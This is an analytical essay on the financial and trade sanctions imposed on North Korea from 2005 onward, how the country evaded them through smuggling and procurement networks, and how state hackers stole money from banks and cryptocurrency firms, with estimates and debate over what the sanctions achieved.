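The larger effect came from banks that the Treasury had not accused of anything. In December 2005 the Treasury warned that North Korea might look for new accounts elsewhere and encouraged banks worldwide to guard against this. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of the campaign, repeated this warning in visits to several countries. Dawn's *US warns banks of Iran, N.Korea stigma* (2006) reports that he told an interviewer no bank would want to be the one still holding Kim Jong Il's money in ten years, and compared such banks to those that had dealt with Nazi Germany.

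*Testimony of Daniel Glaser* (Glaser, 2006) reports that by September 2006 some two dozen institutions had reduced or ended their North Korean business, including some in China, Japan, Vietnam, Mongolia and Singapore. Glaser, Levey's deputy, took the number from press reports, so it is only a rough count. He argued that such measures "unleash market forces" by making banks aware of a risk. A cautious bank would drop even honest North Korean customers, because it could lose its dollar accounts and could not easily tell which customers were honest.

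Nigel Cowie managed Daedong Credit Bank, a mostly foreign-owned bank in Pyongyang that served foreign businesses and had money frozen in Macau. In a talk published as *US Financial Allegations* (Cowie, 2006), he said that other banks abroad had closed the accounts of North Korean banks after warnings from the Treasury. Foreign banks had also told some of his customers to stop accepting payments from North Korea or lose their accounts. He estimated that his own bank's turnover had fallen by more than half.

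Cowie's bank had found a new partner in Mongolia. In February 2006 its couriers flew there with $1 million and 20 million yen in cash, and Mongolian intelligence agents detained them on suspicion of carrying counterfeits. The agents kept the money for two weeks before conceding that every note was genuine.

### What officials said about the damage

Levey told senators in April 2006 that people were describing a "ripple effect around the world" that reduced the flow of illicit cash to the regime (Levey, 2006, *A Current Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Threats and Countermeasures*). By January 2007 he was saying that banks' doubts about this business had cut North Korea off from the international financial system (The Washington Times, 2007). Because the campaign was his, he had an interest in describing it as effective.

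North Korea published no figures on its losses. American officials like to repeat that a North Korean negotiator reportedly said over drinks that the United States had finally found a way to hurt his country. North Korea's official conduct is better evidence of the damage. It refused to continue nuclear talks until the United States lifted what it called sanctions, and in March 2006 one of its diplomats, Li Gun, asked Treasury officials to let it open a dollar account at an American bank. North Korea probably would not have asked if it had easy alternatives.

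But the damage did not extend to the whole economy. North Korea's trade with China rose from about $1.6 billion in 2005 to $1.7 billion in 2006, according to Chinese customs figures. Traders on that border could use yuan, cash or barter, so they had little need for the banks that were closing accounts.

### What the auditors found

Macau's government had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine the bank's North Korean business for the period from January 2002 to September 2005. The firm finished its report in December 2005, but the findings became public only when newspapers obtained copies in 2007.

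The Treasury's most serious charge was that senior managers had agreed to put counterfeit dollars into circulation. The auditors concluded that the bank had not done so. The bank sent large cash deposits to a bank in Hong Kong, which checked them for forgeries. The auditors found one case in which Banco Delta Asia had knowingly handled counterfeits, in 1994, when its staff discovered and reported 100 fake $100 bills, according to the Sun Journal (2007). The auditors also found no evidence for the Treasury's claim that front companies might have laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through the bank.

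South China Morning Post's *Macau bank did not deal in fake notes* reported that the bank's records were so poor that the auditors still could not say with certainty whether any money laundering had taken place. Staff often knew little about the business behind large deposits of cash and gold. Macau's regulator had told the bank in September 2004 to tighten its controls or give up this business, but the bank had carried on.

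Au argued that the Treasury had reviewed more than 300,000 pages of the bank's files without citing a specific case of North Korean money laundering. In *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (Au, 2007), he also claimed that American agents had asked him after the 1994 incident to keep his North Korean customers because he was willing to cooperate with their investigation. The Treasury stood by its case, and its *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia* lists practices such as hiding the names of people who sent money and moving large round sums for no apparent reason. These practices are typical warning signs of laundering, but they don't prove it.

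In August 2020 the Treasury withdrew the finding to settle a lawsuit by the bank, according to FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)* (2020). The Treasury did not concede that the finding had been wrong, and less than a year earlier it had refused to lift the ban because it thought the bank's controls were still inadequate.

The public evidence therefore supports a charge of gross carelessness much better than one of passing counterfeits. This made little difference to the effect, because other banks feared losing their dollar accounts, and the Treasury could close those accounts without proving anything in public.

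### The walkout and the nuclear test

The Treasury acted during the Six-Party Talks, in which the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas were negotiating over North Korea's nuclear program. On 19 September 2005, four days after its announcement, the six governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons. They met once more in November, and then North Korea stayed away because of the frozen money.

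American officials at first insisted that the bank was a law enforcement matter unrelated to the talks. North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles in July 2006 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October. The Security Council responded with the first UN sanctions on the country. The talks resumed in December, and American officials now held parallel discussions with North Korea about the bank.

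On 13 February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor within 60 days in return for aid. The agreement did not mention the frozen accounts, but both sides understood that the United States would resolve the matter.

### How the money went back

Returning $25 million took more than three months. On 14 March the Treasury finalized its ban on Banco Delta Asia. Five days later, in the U.S. Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*, Glaser announced that the money would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing. He said North Korea had promised to spend it on the "betterment of the North Korean people". NCNK reports that the Treasury had earlier wanted to release only the part it considered legitimate, about half.

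No bank would take the money directly from Banco Delta Asia. The State Department wanted the transfer to go through, but a bank that accepted it would be doing business with an institution the Treasury had just banned. The American bank Wachovia considered helping but did not handle the transfer. North Korea could have collected the money in cash but insisted on a bank transfer. Most analysts thought it wanted to show other banks that they could deal with North Korea again. The reactor was still running when the April deadline passed.

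Russia eventually agreed to help. The money went from Macau's monetary authority to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then to Russia's central bank, and finally to a North Korean account at Dalcombank, a commercial bank in the Russian Far East. A leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, *Transmittal of USG Assurances Regarding Banco Delta Asia* (2007), gives the amount as about $23 million. It also contains written guarantees to Russia that the transfer broke no American law, that the United States would not punish anyone in Russia for taking part, and that the United States would cover any costs if somebody challenged the transaction. Dalcombank forwarded the money on 25 June, according to Trend's *Dalcombank transfers Macao funds to N. Korea* (2007). North Korea shut down the reactor in July.

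The United States thus found it much easier to frighten banks than to reassure them. This weakens financial pressure as a bargaining tool, because the other side has less reason to make concessions if it doubts that relief will follow.

### The argument that the pressure ended too soon

Many of the officials who ran the campaign think that it was working and that Washington gave it up for too little. Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official who was a White House security adviser during the campaign, told senators that financial pressure has to be constant and that the United States had repeatedly relaxed it or rewarded North Korea after provocations (Zarate 2017, *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions*). Congressman Edward Royce credited "concerted pressure" for the progress of early 2007. Testimony to Congress published by Iran Watch describes section 311 as "extremely effective"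 against North Korea's weapons and smuggling networks and criticizes the return of the money.

The speed and reach of the banks' withdrawal support this view, as does the fall in Daedong's turnover. North Korea also spent more than a year demanding the return of a fairly small sum, which suggests it cared mainly about access to banks.

The evidence that the pressure changed nuclear policy is weaker. North Korea tested a bomb a year after the freeze, using plutonium it already had. It returned to the talks after the United States agreed to discuss the accounts, possibly because of that concession. By then it also faced UN sanctions and China's anger, so nobody can isolate the effect of the pressure through banks. Washington's concessions in 2007 were only partial. The ban on Banco Delta Asia stayed in force for another thirteen years, and nothing obliged other banks to take North Korean customers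 back. Nobody knows whether further actions against other banks would have achieved more.

### The argument that it wrecked an agreement

Critics say the Treasury undermined a disarmament deal just as diplomats were concluding it. John McGlynn makes this case in *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea’s Frozen Funds & US Undermining* (2007). In an earlier article, *Financial Sanctions & North Korea*, he argues that Washington was presenting a sanctions campaign as law enforcement. The order of events fits the critics' view. North Korea boycotted the talks over the money, tested a bomb during the boycott, and shut down its reactor within weeks of getting the money back. The audit also gives the critics some support, because it contradicted the main public justification for the Treasury's action.

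However, the September 2005 agreement was already fragile. The day after signing it, North Korea said it would not disarm until it received a power reactor, which the United States did not intend to supply soon. North Korea had also obtained centrifuges from A. Q. Khan and was still denying that it had an enrichment program. Without the freeze, the talks might have lasted longer and the 2006 test might have come later, but there is little reason to think North Korea would have given up its weapons.

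Critics also say that the episode taught North Korea to stop depending on banks. Cowie had warned in 2006 that the measures would push business underground. He said he had refused an offer from someone abroad to take cash deposits of any size and send them on in amounts under $10,000, small enough to escape banks' checks. His own bank, Daedong, became an example. The Treasury said when it sanctioned Daedong in 2013 that the bank had used a front company since at least 2006 to make payments that other banks would have avoided.

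North Korea mostly stopped using banks under its own name and relied more on Chinese companies, which still needed bank accounts to move its money. Zarate describes one of them, Dandong Hongxiang. American prosecutors accused it of moving at least $75 million, three times the amount frozen in Macau, through the US financial system for North Korea between 2009 and 2015. North Korea had bought goods through front companies well before 2005, so the freeze probably sped up this change without causing it.

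## The trade bans of 2016 and 2017 and the dispute over what they achieved

North Korea exported about $2.8 billion of goods in 2016, more than a hundred times the sum that Macau had frozen ten years earlier. Most of these exports were coal, clothing, iron ore and seafood, and most went to China. By the end of 2017 the Security Council had banned exports of all four. Recorded exports then fell by more than 90%, but North Korea kept building weapons. Specialists disagree about why the loss of income did not stop it.

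### What happened to trade

The most widely used figures come from KOTRA, a South Korean state trade agency. They show North Korea's exports falling by 37% in 2017, when most of the bans applied for only part of the year (Aju Business Daily), and by another 86% in 2018, the first full year of the bans (The Japan Times, 2019). The figures below are in billions of dollars, and those for 2016 are from the OECD.

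| Year | Exports | Imports | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 2017 | 1.77 | 3.78 | 2.01 |
| 2018 | 0.24 | 2.60 | 2.36 |
| 2019 | 0.28 | 2.97 | 2.69 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2021 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2025 | 0.47 | 2.66 | 2.19 |

Imports fell much less than exports because North Korea could still legally buy food, consumer goods and some oil. In 2019 it bought ten times as much as it sold, according to Asia Economy's *Last Year North Korea's Foreign Trade Volume Reached 3.24 Billion USD*. It must have covered the difference with loans, gifts or money that does not appear in the trade figures.

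North Korea's exports in 2025 were the highest since 2017, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026), but only about a sixth of the 2016 level. The leading product was prepared feathers and down, a customs category that also includes wigs. North Korean workers make wigs from hair that Chinese companies send them, and no UN resolution bans the sale of wigs. Trade with China rose another 20% in the first half of 2026, to $1.5 billion, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site.

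All these figures have serious weaknesses. North Korea publishes no trade data, so KOTRA relies on other countries' customs records, and China accounts for 98% of the total. *China-DPRK Trade* (Haggard and Zhang, 2024) describes how, after the 2009 nuclear test, China's customs bureau moved several months of trade with North Korea into a general category for other Asian countries. Chinese customs put 2025 trade between the two countries at $2.73 billion, according to AFP's *China-North Korea trade recovers to near pre-pandemic levels* (2026), while KOTRA's figures imply about $3.07 billion. Most of that gap is probably crude oil, which China doesn't report and KOTRA estimates. Chinese aid can appear as ordinary exports even if North Korea never paid for it. The figures also leave out smuggling and services, such as the work of North Koreans abroad.

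Evidence of the damage inside North Korea is mixed. The Bank of Korea estimated that the economy shrank by about 3.5% in 2017 and 4% in 2018. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, used data on North Korean firms to identify the regions the bans should have hurt most, and found that those regions became sharply darker at night. It also found that the import bans raised market prices. But the price of rice and the exchange rate, which usually swing in a crisis, stayed fairly steady, according to the Cato Institute (2021). Both findings can be true because China kept selling food, so people could still buy rice while mines and clothing factories lost their customers.

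### How oil got in

North Korea produces almost no oil, so the cap of 500,000 barrels of refined fuel a year was potentially the most damaging limit on its imports. It got around the cap mainly through ship-to-ship transfers, in which two tankers meet in open water, often at night and with their tracking transponders off, and one pumps its cargo into the other. The second ship then takes the fuel to Nampo, North Korea's main oil port, and North Korea need not appear in the seller's papers.

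The UN Panel of Experts (2020) traced one supply chain. Between 28 September and 11 November 2019, an Indian-flagged tanker made five transfers to a ship called the *Yun Hong 8* in the East China Sea. A company with a Dubai address had chartered the tanker, and the company's representative on board directed the deliveries. A US patrol photographed the ships and broadcast warnings every few hours that trade with sanctions-breakers was illegal. The tanker's captain gave the *Yun Hong 8*'s crew paint to change their ship's name to *Yun Hong 18*. He recorded the false name in his documents, and two more transfers followed.

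The five transfers came to 6,297 tons of diesel-type fuel. At the UN's conversion rate of about 7.6 barrels to the ton, that is

6,297 × 7.62 ≈ 48,000 barrels,

or almost a tenth of North Korea's annual allowance, delivered by one supplier in six weeks. At the market price of around $75 a barrel it was worth about $3.6 million, though North Korea probably paid more because everyone involved was taking a risk.

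The United States counted 221 unreported fuel deliveries in the first ten months of 2019. North Korean tankers made 157 of them after taking on fuel from other ships at sea. Foreign-flagged tankers made the other 64 by sailing straight into Nampo, which is cheaper and faster. Photographs show ships arriving but not how full they are, so the total depends on the load assumed. The deliveries came to almost three times the annual cap if the ships were a third full, and almost eight times if they were nearly full. China and Russia had meanwhile reported sales of about 409,000 barrels, well below the cap.

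In June 2019 the United States and 25 other countries asked the UN sanctions committee to declare that North Korea had reached the cap on refined oil imports and to stop all further sales. Russia called this premature and China asked for more evidence. The committee reached no consensus, so the sales continued. South Korean intelligence thinks that refined oil imports in 2025 were more than seven times the cap, according to a lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026).

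### Coal, fish and workers

North Korea exported coal by similar methods. A government that the Panel of Experts did not name reported that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tons between January and August 2019. About three-quarters of it was transferred from North Korean ships to Chinese barges at sea. At the $100 a ton that the government assumed, the coal was worth $370 million, more than all of North Korea's official exports that year.

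This estimate may be too high. South Korean researchers put the income from smuggled coal at only $116 million for all of 2019, according to figures reproduced by Haggard and Zhang. Part of the gap could be due to price, since a buyer of banned coal can demand a large discount. Two of the panel's experts also wanted more evidence for the tonnage. The trade continues on a smaller scale. South Korean intelligence estimates exports of 1.5 million tons in 2025 and thinks North Korea has been trying to pass off more of its coal as Russian.

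North Korea also sold Chinese boats the right to fish in its waters, a trade the Security Council had banned in December 2017. The South Korean researchers estimate from satellite counts of the boats that these sales brought in $98 million in 2018 and $246 million in 2019.

Workers abroad were another source of income. In 2017 US officials believed that nearly 100,000 of them worked in places such as Russian logging camps, Chinese factories and Gulf building sites, and that they earned the state around $500 million a year. The Security Council ordered governments to send them home by 22 December 2019. By February 2020 only about 50 governments had told the UN what they had done. Many workers returned on student or visitor visas. Joseph DeThomas, a former US diplomat, points out in 38 North's *Takeaways From the UN Panel of Experts Report* (2020) that this was bound to be the easiest ban to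 evade, because any country that wants the workers can adjust its own paperwork.

DeThomas concluded that North Korea had "won" the sanctions struggle in 2019. That is fair for oil, but it overstates how well North Korea replaced its lost income. Official exports, coal and fishing rights together brought in between $640 million and $900 million in 2019, depending on which coal estimate is right, which is less than a third of what official exports earned in 2016. Katzeff Silberstein (2020), in *The Latest UN Panel of Experts Report and the North Korean Economy*, adds that smuggling is expensive because North Korea has to pay its partners for the risk. The bans therefore probably cost North Korea well over a billion dollars a year, though wages from abroad and cryptocurrency theft made up some of the loss.

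Yet a government that put weapons first could still afford the $600 million or so a year that the program may cost.

### The request at Hanoi

The clearest sign that the bans hurt came from North Korea. Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, but they reached no deal. Trump told reporters that Kim had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety" (Fortune, 2019). North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, contradicted him at a press conference after midnight.

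Ri said that North Korea had asked for relief from five of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions, all five passed in 2016 and 2017, as Asia Times reported. In return it would permanently dismantle its plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon with American experts watching, according to CNN's *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions* (2019). Ri counted the resolutions correctly, but Trump's account was closer to the economic truth because those five contained nearly all the limits on ordinary trade. Frank Aum, a former Pentagon adviser on North Korea, said in The Hanoi Times' *North Korea stages late-night press meeting in Hanoi, explaining no-deal summit* that Washington would see them as the heart of the sanctions.

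North Korea asked to have its export income restored but did not ask for relief from the older embargo on weapons and nuclear goods. This suggests that it had found ways to live with the embargo and that losing the income hurt more. The trade bans were almost certainly doing harm, since it offered its main nuclear site in exchange for relief from them. But the offer also shows how little the pressure had achieved. Kim would have kept his warheads, his missiles and at least one enrichment plant elsewhere, and he did not improve the offer after Trump refused it.

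### The closed border

In January 2020 North Korea shut its borders to keep out Covid-19. It stopped nearly all freight and ordered guards to shoot people who crossed illegally. Recorded trade fell by 73% that year to $863 million, according to Jeong's *North Korea's Foreign Trade Fell 73.4% Year-on-Year Last Year Due to Sanctions*. It fell again in 2021 to $713 million, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea's Foreign Trade Shrinks*. The UN bans had roughly halved total trade between 2016 and 2019, and the closure cut what remained by more than three-quarters by 2021.

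Smuggling also shrank. The UN Panel of Experts found that coal shipments had largely stopped by late July 2020, although oil deliveries were still several times the cap.

North Korea kept working on its weapons throughout. It first paraded the Hwasong-17 in October 2020. It restarted the Yongbyon reactor in 2021, according to the IAEA, and tested several new kinds of missile that autumn. In 2022, with the border still mostly shut, it launched more ballistic missiles than in any earlier year.

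For two years, North Korea imposed a tighter blockade on itself than the Security Council ever had, and the weapons program survived. This is strong evidence that the program does not depend on a steady flow of ordinary imports, but weaker evidence about what a blockade by other countries would do. The government chose what came in, so it could admit fuel and missile parts while keeping out nearly everything else. It could also use up stocks, and the closure did not affect whatever money it held abroad. A hostile blockade would try to cut off the fuel, the parts and the money.

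### The cost to ordinary people

Some of the harm fell on people with no part in the weapons program. The Security Council's ban on machinery and metal goods also covered water pipes and some medical equipment, so aid agencies had to ask for exemptions and wait. Banks were an even bigger problem, because for long periods none would carry the money that agencies could legally send to their offices in Pyongyang. In 2020, the UN Panel of Experts mentioned the lack of a banking channel among the harms it had observed. The panel also found that the UN had become much faster at granting exemptions.

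Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total harm to civilians. *The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (2019), a study for a campaign that wants the sanctions lifted, attributed 3,968 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children, to delays and funding shortfalls in UN aid programs. Part of that figure reflects donors' reluctance to give, which had other causes besides sanctions. *First Do No Harm* (Park and Kim, 2020) sets out the concerns about health care. Kee Park is a neurosurgeon who has led more than 20 medical delegations to the country. The Panel of Experts accepted that sanctions probably hurt civilians but thought it impossible to separate their effect from that of the government's own policies.

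Those policies did great damage. The border closure cut off medicine and fertilizer more completely than any UN resolution had, and it crushed the small-scale smuggling that many families near China depended on.

### Were the sanctions ever enforced?

Joshua Stanton, a lawyer who helped Congress draft the 2016 US sanctions law, thinks nobody has tried strong sanctions on North Korea, so they cannot have failed. In One Free Korea's *What North Korea sanctions?* (April 2017), he used counts of the people and companies on US sanctions lists to show that North Korea was far from the most sanctioned country. He held the same view after the trade bans. In One Free Korea's *The Myth of Maximum Pressure* (2018), he accepted that income from coal and seafood matters but complained that Washington was concentrating on ships, which he considered the second-best way to cut off that income, after targeting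 banks.

Bruce Klingner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington institute, makes the same case. His paper *Trump’s New North Korea Sanctions Are Good, but Not Tough Enough* says the United States had fined European banks $12 billion for laundering money for Iran but had not fined a single Chinese bank over North Korea, even after a senior congressman named twelve that it should punish. He later wrote in *The U.S. Should Implement Maximum Pressure After Failed Hanoi Summit* that the government was still not fully enforcing its own laws.

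The record largely supports them on banks. In 2017 the Treasury cut off the Bank of Dandong, a small lender near the North Korean border, but it left the large Chinese banks alone. They are less convincing on trade in goods, at least for the first year. The economist William Brown found "tough adherence" to the bans in China's customs data for 2018, when its recorded imports from North Korea fell by 88%. China seems to have enforced the bans seriously and then relaxed. Haggard and Zhang link the change to Xi Jinping's five meetings with Kim in 2018 and 2019, the failed Hanoi summit and worsening relations between China and the United States.

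DeThomas had already answered Stanton in 38 North's *Reality Check on North Korean Sanctions* (2016). He agreed that decades of negotiation had failed but thought the measures Stanton wanted could not be taken at an acceptable level of risk. Cutting off a large Chinese bank could have set off a financial crisis or a trade war. Stanton may be right that such a step would have worked, but no president has been willing to try it. Whether leaders will take the risk matters as much as whether the step would work, because the same reluctance is likely whenever the target state has a powerful neighbor.

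### Better buyers, and people who bear the cost

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT argued in 2016 that sanctions had made North Korea better at buying what it needed. Park had interviewed defectors who had been officials of North Korea's state trading companies. They told him that as sanctions made the business riskier, the companies paid higher commissions, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen. The North Koreans moved to China to work beside them. A middleman could order a part from a foreign firm's Chinese branch as an ordinary local sale, which customs officers in the supplier's country would not see. Park called the result a "sanctions paradox", according to Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016). Advisor Perspectives (2017) reports that he compared North Korea to antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

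This argument explains well how the weapons program kept getting foreign parts, but its evidence comes from a small group of defectors and from the years before the trade bans. A company may become more skilled at buying parts and still pay more for each one, so better procurement doesn't prove that the sanctions helped North Korea overall. The argument also doesn't really contradict Stanton's, since the Chinese government let the middlemen work openly.

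Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland emphasize North Korea's domestic politics. In *Hard Target* (2017), they argue that a government that faces no elections and crushes protest can shift the hardship caused by sanctions onto its people while protecting the army and the elite. They had seen it do something similar during the famine of the 1990s, which they estimate killed between 600,000 and a million people. As foreign aid arrived, the government bought less food abroad, which freed money for other uses.

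*International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (Lee 2016) offers some support from satellite images. When sanctions increased, Pyongyang, manufacturing cities and trading towns near China became brighter at night relative to the rest of the country. Favoritism is one possible reason, but a shift in trade toward China would also brighten the border towns.

Stanton would reply that his measures target the leadership's foreign bank accounts, and that the leadership cannot so easily shift those losses onto farmers. The border closure doesn't settle whether he is right, because it hurt farmers and left the accounts alone. But it is strong evidence against the hope that general economic hardship will force North Korea to disarm.

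### The argument that Washington missed chances for a deal

Siegfried Hecker, the American scientist who saw the centrifuge hall in 2010, thinks this debate gives sanctions too much importance. In *Hinge Points* (2023) he argues that the United States repeatedly gave up limited agreements because they were incomplete. In 2002 it confronted North Korea over uranium enrichment, then at an early stage, and lost a freeze on plutonium that was holding. He thinks the United States should have explored the Yongbyon offer further at Hanoi. The site had North Korea's only source of plutonium and of tritium, a gas that makes nuclear weapons more powerful.

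Critics usually object that North Korea cheated on earlier agreements, would have cheated again, and could have kept enriching uranium at other sites. Hecker replies that inspectors in the country would have slowed the program and revealed more about it. The arsenal has grown several times over since 2016, so even an imperfect limit might have been very useful. If Hecker is right, the trade bans gave Washington bargaining power that it did not use.

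### Why North Korea is an unusual case

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, gives a reason not to treat North Korea as a typical case. In the late 1970s, new American laws made countries seeking a bomb much more likely to lose US aid. Miller found that countries that depended on the United States rarely started weapons programs after that, so the threat worked without being carried out. The governments that went ahead mostly had little American trade or aid to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed. Sanctions were therefore imposed mostly in the hardest cases, and North Korea, which had almost no trade with the United States, is among the hardest.

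The outcome was different in Iraq. The Security Council banned nearly all its trade in August 1990, and foreign navies enforced the ban at sea. After Iraq lost the 1991 war, UN inspectors destroyed its nuclear facilities. From 1996 it could sell oil again, but the buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. The embargo caused great suffering among Iraqi civilians, and Saddam Hussein's government still collected about $11 billion through smuggling and kickbacks before the American invasion in 2003, about as much as North Korea's entire weapons program may have cost. Yet the American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards concluded that its nuclear program had ended in 1991 and never restarted. Iraq had money, but it had lost its facilities, had inspectors in the country for most of the 1990s, and had no neighbor like China willing to protect it.

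## How theft became state income, 2014 to 2024

The trade bans cut North Korea's export income by more than $2 billion a year, and hacking made up part of the loss. The country had earned money illegally before, as the journalist Jean Lee (2023) told a congressional committee. Its most profitable crimes until the late 2010s were cigarette smuggling and counterfeiting money, according to *Beyond Lazarus*, a study by two cybersecurity firms (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026).

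North Korea's hackers started as spies and saboteurs. In November 2014 they broke into the film company Sony Pictures and published its confidential files, which earned them no money. Within about a year they were using the same skills against banks.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent its payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging network that most of the world's banks use. North Korean hackers got into the bank's computers after employees opened an infected job application. About a year later, on the evening of 4 February 2016, they used the bank's SWIFT terminal to send the New York Fed 35 orders totaling $951 million.

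The hackers had chosen a date when the banks would be slow to respond. The next day was a Friday, when offices in Dhaka are closed. New York then closed for the weekend, and Monday was a holiday in Manila, where most of the money was going. The hackers had also disabled the printer that recorded the bank's SWIFT messages, so its staff took days to understand what had happened.

Most of the theft still failed. The New York Fed paid five orders worth $101 million and held back the other 30, worth $850 million, partly through luck. The receiving bank's branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company on a sanctions list, so the orders got a closer look. One of the five payments, $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, was returned after the hackers misspelled "foundation" and a bank along the route asked questions.

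The remaining $81 million reached four accounts in Manila that accomplices had opened under false names. The accomplices withdrew the money and passed it through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. Philippine authorities later recovered about $15 million. Published figures for the loss vary because some writers, including Clifford and colleagues, count the $101 million that left New York, while others count only the $81 million that reached Manila.

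The hackers got less than 9% of what they had tried to take, before paying anyone who helped them. A bank transfer passes through several institutions, and any of them can delay it, refuse it or send it back. In October 2017 hackers sent about $60 million out of a Taiwanese bank, Far Eastern International, which recovered all but about $500,000. American prosecutors later accused North Korean hackers of trying to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks between 2015 and 2019. Most of those attempts failed, and banks tightened their SWIFT security after 2016.

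Extortion paid even less. In May 2017, the WannaCry attackers locked more than 300,000 computers around the world and demanded bitcoin to release them, but victims paid only about $140,000.

### The move to cryptocurrency

North Korea turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The industry was growing fast and had weak security and little regulation. Recorded Future (2023), an American security firm, reports that North Korean hackers first targeted South Korean companies during the 2017 price boom and then exchanges worldwide.

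An exchange may notice a theft within minutes and still be unable to get the coins back, because cryptocurrency transfers are normally irreversible.

The Ronin theft of March 2022 shows how much this helped the hackers. Ronin is a blockchain that the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money into the game through a "bridge", which held the coins they deposited on Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, and issued matching tokens on Ronin. The bridge therefore held hundreds of millions of dollars of players' money in one place.

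Nine computers called validators controlled withdrawals, and any five could approve one. Sky Mavis ran four of them. A fifth belonged to an organization of players, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. That arrangement had ended, but nobody had revoked the permission. A hacker who got into Sky Mavis could therefore get all five signatures needed to approve a withdrawal.

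Press reports say the hackers got in when a Sky Mavis engineer opened a fake job offer. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* (2024) describes their usual method as sending employees emails and LinkedIn messages with infected attachments. On 23 March the hackers withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a stablecoin, in two transactions. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a customer could not withdraw his money.

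The two thefts required similar skills, but the second involved no intermediary bank that could question a misspelled word, so the hackers received the full amount they tried to transfer. By September 2022 investigators had recovered about $30 million of it.

The value of the haul depends on the day. Ether cost about $3,000 when the hackers took it and about $3,400 when Sky Mavis found out:

173,600 × $3,000 + $25.5 million ≈ $546 million

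173,600 × $3,400 + $25.5 million ≈ $616 million

In June 2022 ether fell to around $1,100, so any ether North Korea still held from the Ronin theft had lost about two-thirds of its value. Jenny Jun (2023), a political scientist, cited the theft when she warned Congress not to treat the value stolen as the government's income. An unknown share also goes to the people who launder the coins.

### The organization behind the thefts

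The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, commands the country's most capable hackers and reports directly to Kim Jong Un. The government formed the bureau in 2009 by merging several spying and commando organizations. In 2026 the government renamed it the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, according to Clifford and colleagues.

Most of the hackers who steal money work in one part of the bureau, the 110 Research Institute. The MSMT says that the bureau set up a team there in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had succeeded in stealing from banks. That team later became two groups, which Western investigators call CryptoCore and TraderTraitor. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for the much larger theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Older reports use "Lazarus Group", a security firm's nickname, for nearly all North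 Korean hackers.

North Korean schools pick out children who are good at mathematics and send the best, aged 11 to 17, to special schools such as Kumsong in Pyongyang. They go on to Kim Il Sung University, Kim Chaek University of Technology or a military college, and some have about ten years of training by the time they graduate. Their families may get extra rations and permission to live in the capital. Recorded Future adds that these students get access to technology, and sometimes foreign travel, that other North Koreans do not have. The training and benefits cost the government very little foreign currency.

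Estimates of the number of cyber staff come mainly from South Korea, whose defense ministry put it at 6,800 for years. By 2023 South Korea's estimate was around 10,000, according to SoS-VO's *North Korea Makes 50% of Income from Cyberattacks*. These numbers are of limited use because they don't separate thieves from spies and support staff. A small part of the workforce probably brings in most of the money. TraderTraitor carried out ten of the 31 thefts the MSMT lists for 2024, and those ten account for $1.0 billion of the $1.19 billion total.

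### How much North Korea stole

The most quoted total comes from the UN Panel of Experts, which reported in March 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. It valued them at about $3 billion, an average of roughly $430 million a year. Other estimates are quite different, especially for 2022.

| Period | Estimated theft | Who counted |
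|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | $1.2 billion | South Korean intelligence |
| 2022 | $630 million | South Korean authorities |
| 2022 | Over $1 billion | A security firm quoted by the Panel of Experts |
| 2022 | Almost $1.7 billion | Chainalysis, an American blockchain-tracing firm |
| 2017 to 2023 | About $3 billion | Panel of Experts |
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | MSMT, with Chainalysis and the security firm Mandiant |

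South Korea's spy agency announced its figure in December 2022, according to OPB's *North Korea has hacked $1.2 billion in crypto and other assets* (2022). The panel relayed the next two figures, according to Lederer's *North Korean hackers have stolen up to $1 billion in virtual assets* (2023). The highest figure comes from OCCRP's *U.S. and South Korea Sanction North Korean Cybercrime Bureaus* (2023).

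The panel thought that changing coin prices had probably affected the estimates for 2022, and the figures support this. The thefts from two bridges, Ronin ($615 million) and Horizon ($100 million), add up to more than South Korea's estimate for the whole year. But ether cost only about $1,200 when South Korea announced its estimate, so the Ronin coins would have been worth little more than $200 million by then. If the agency used prices from late 2022, its estimate understates what the victims lost, though it may be closer to what North Korea could still sell the coins for.

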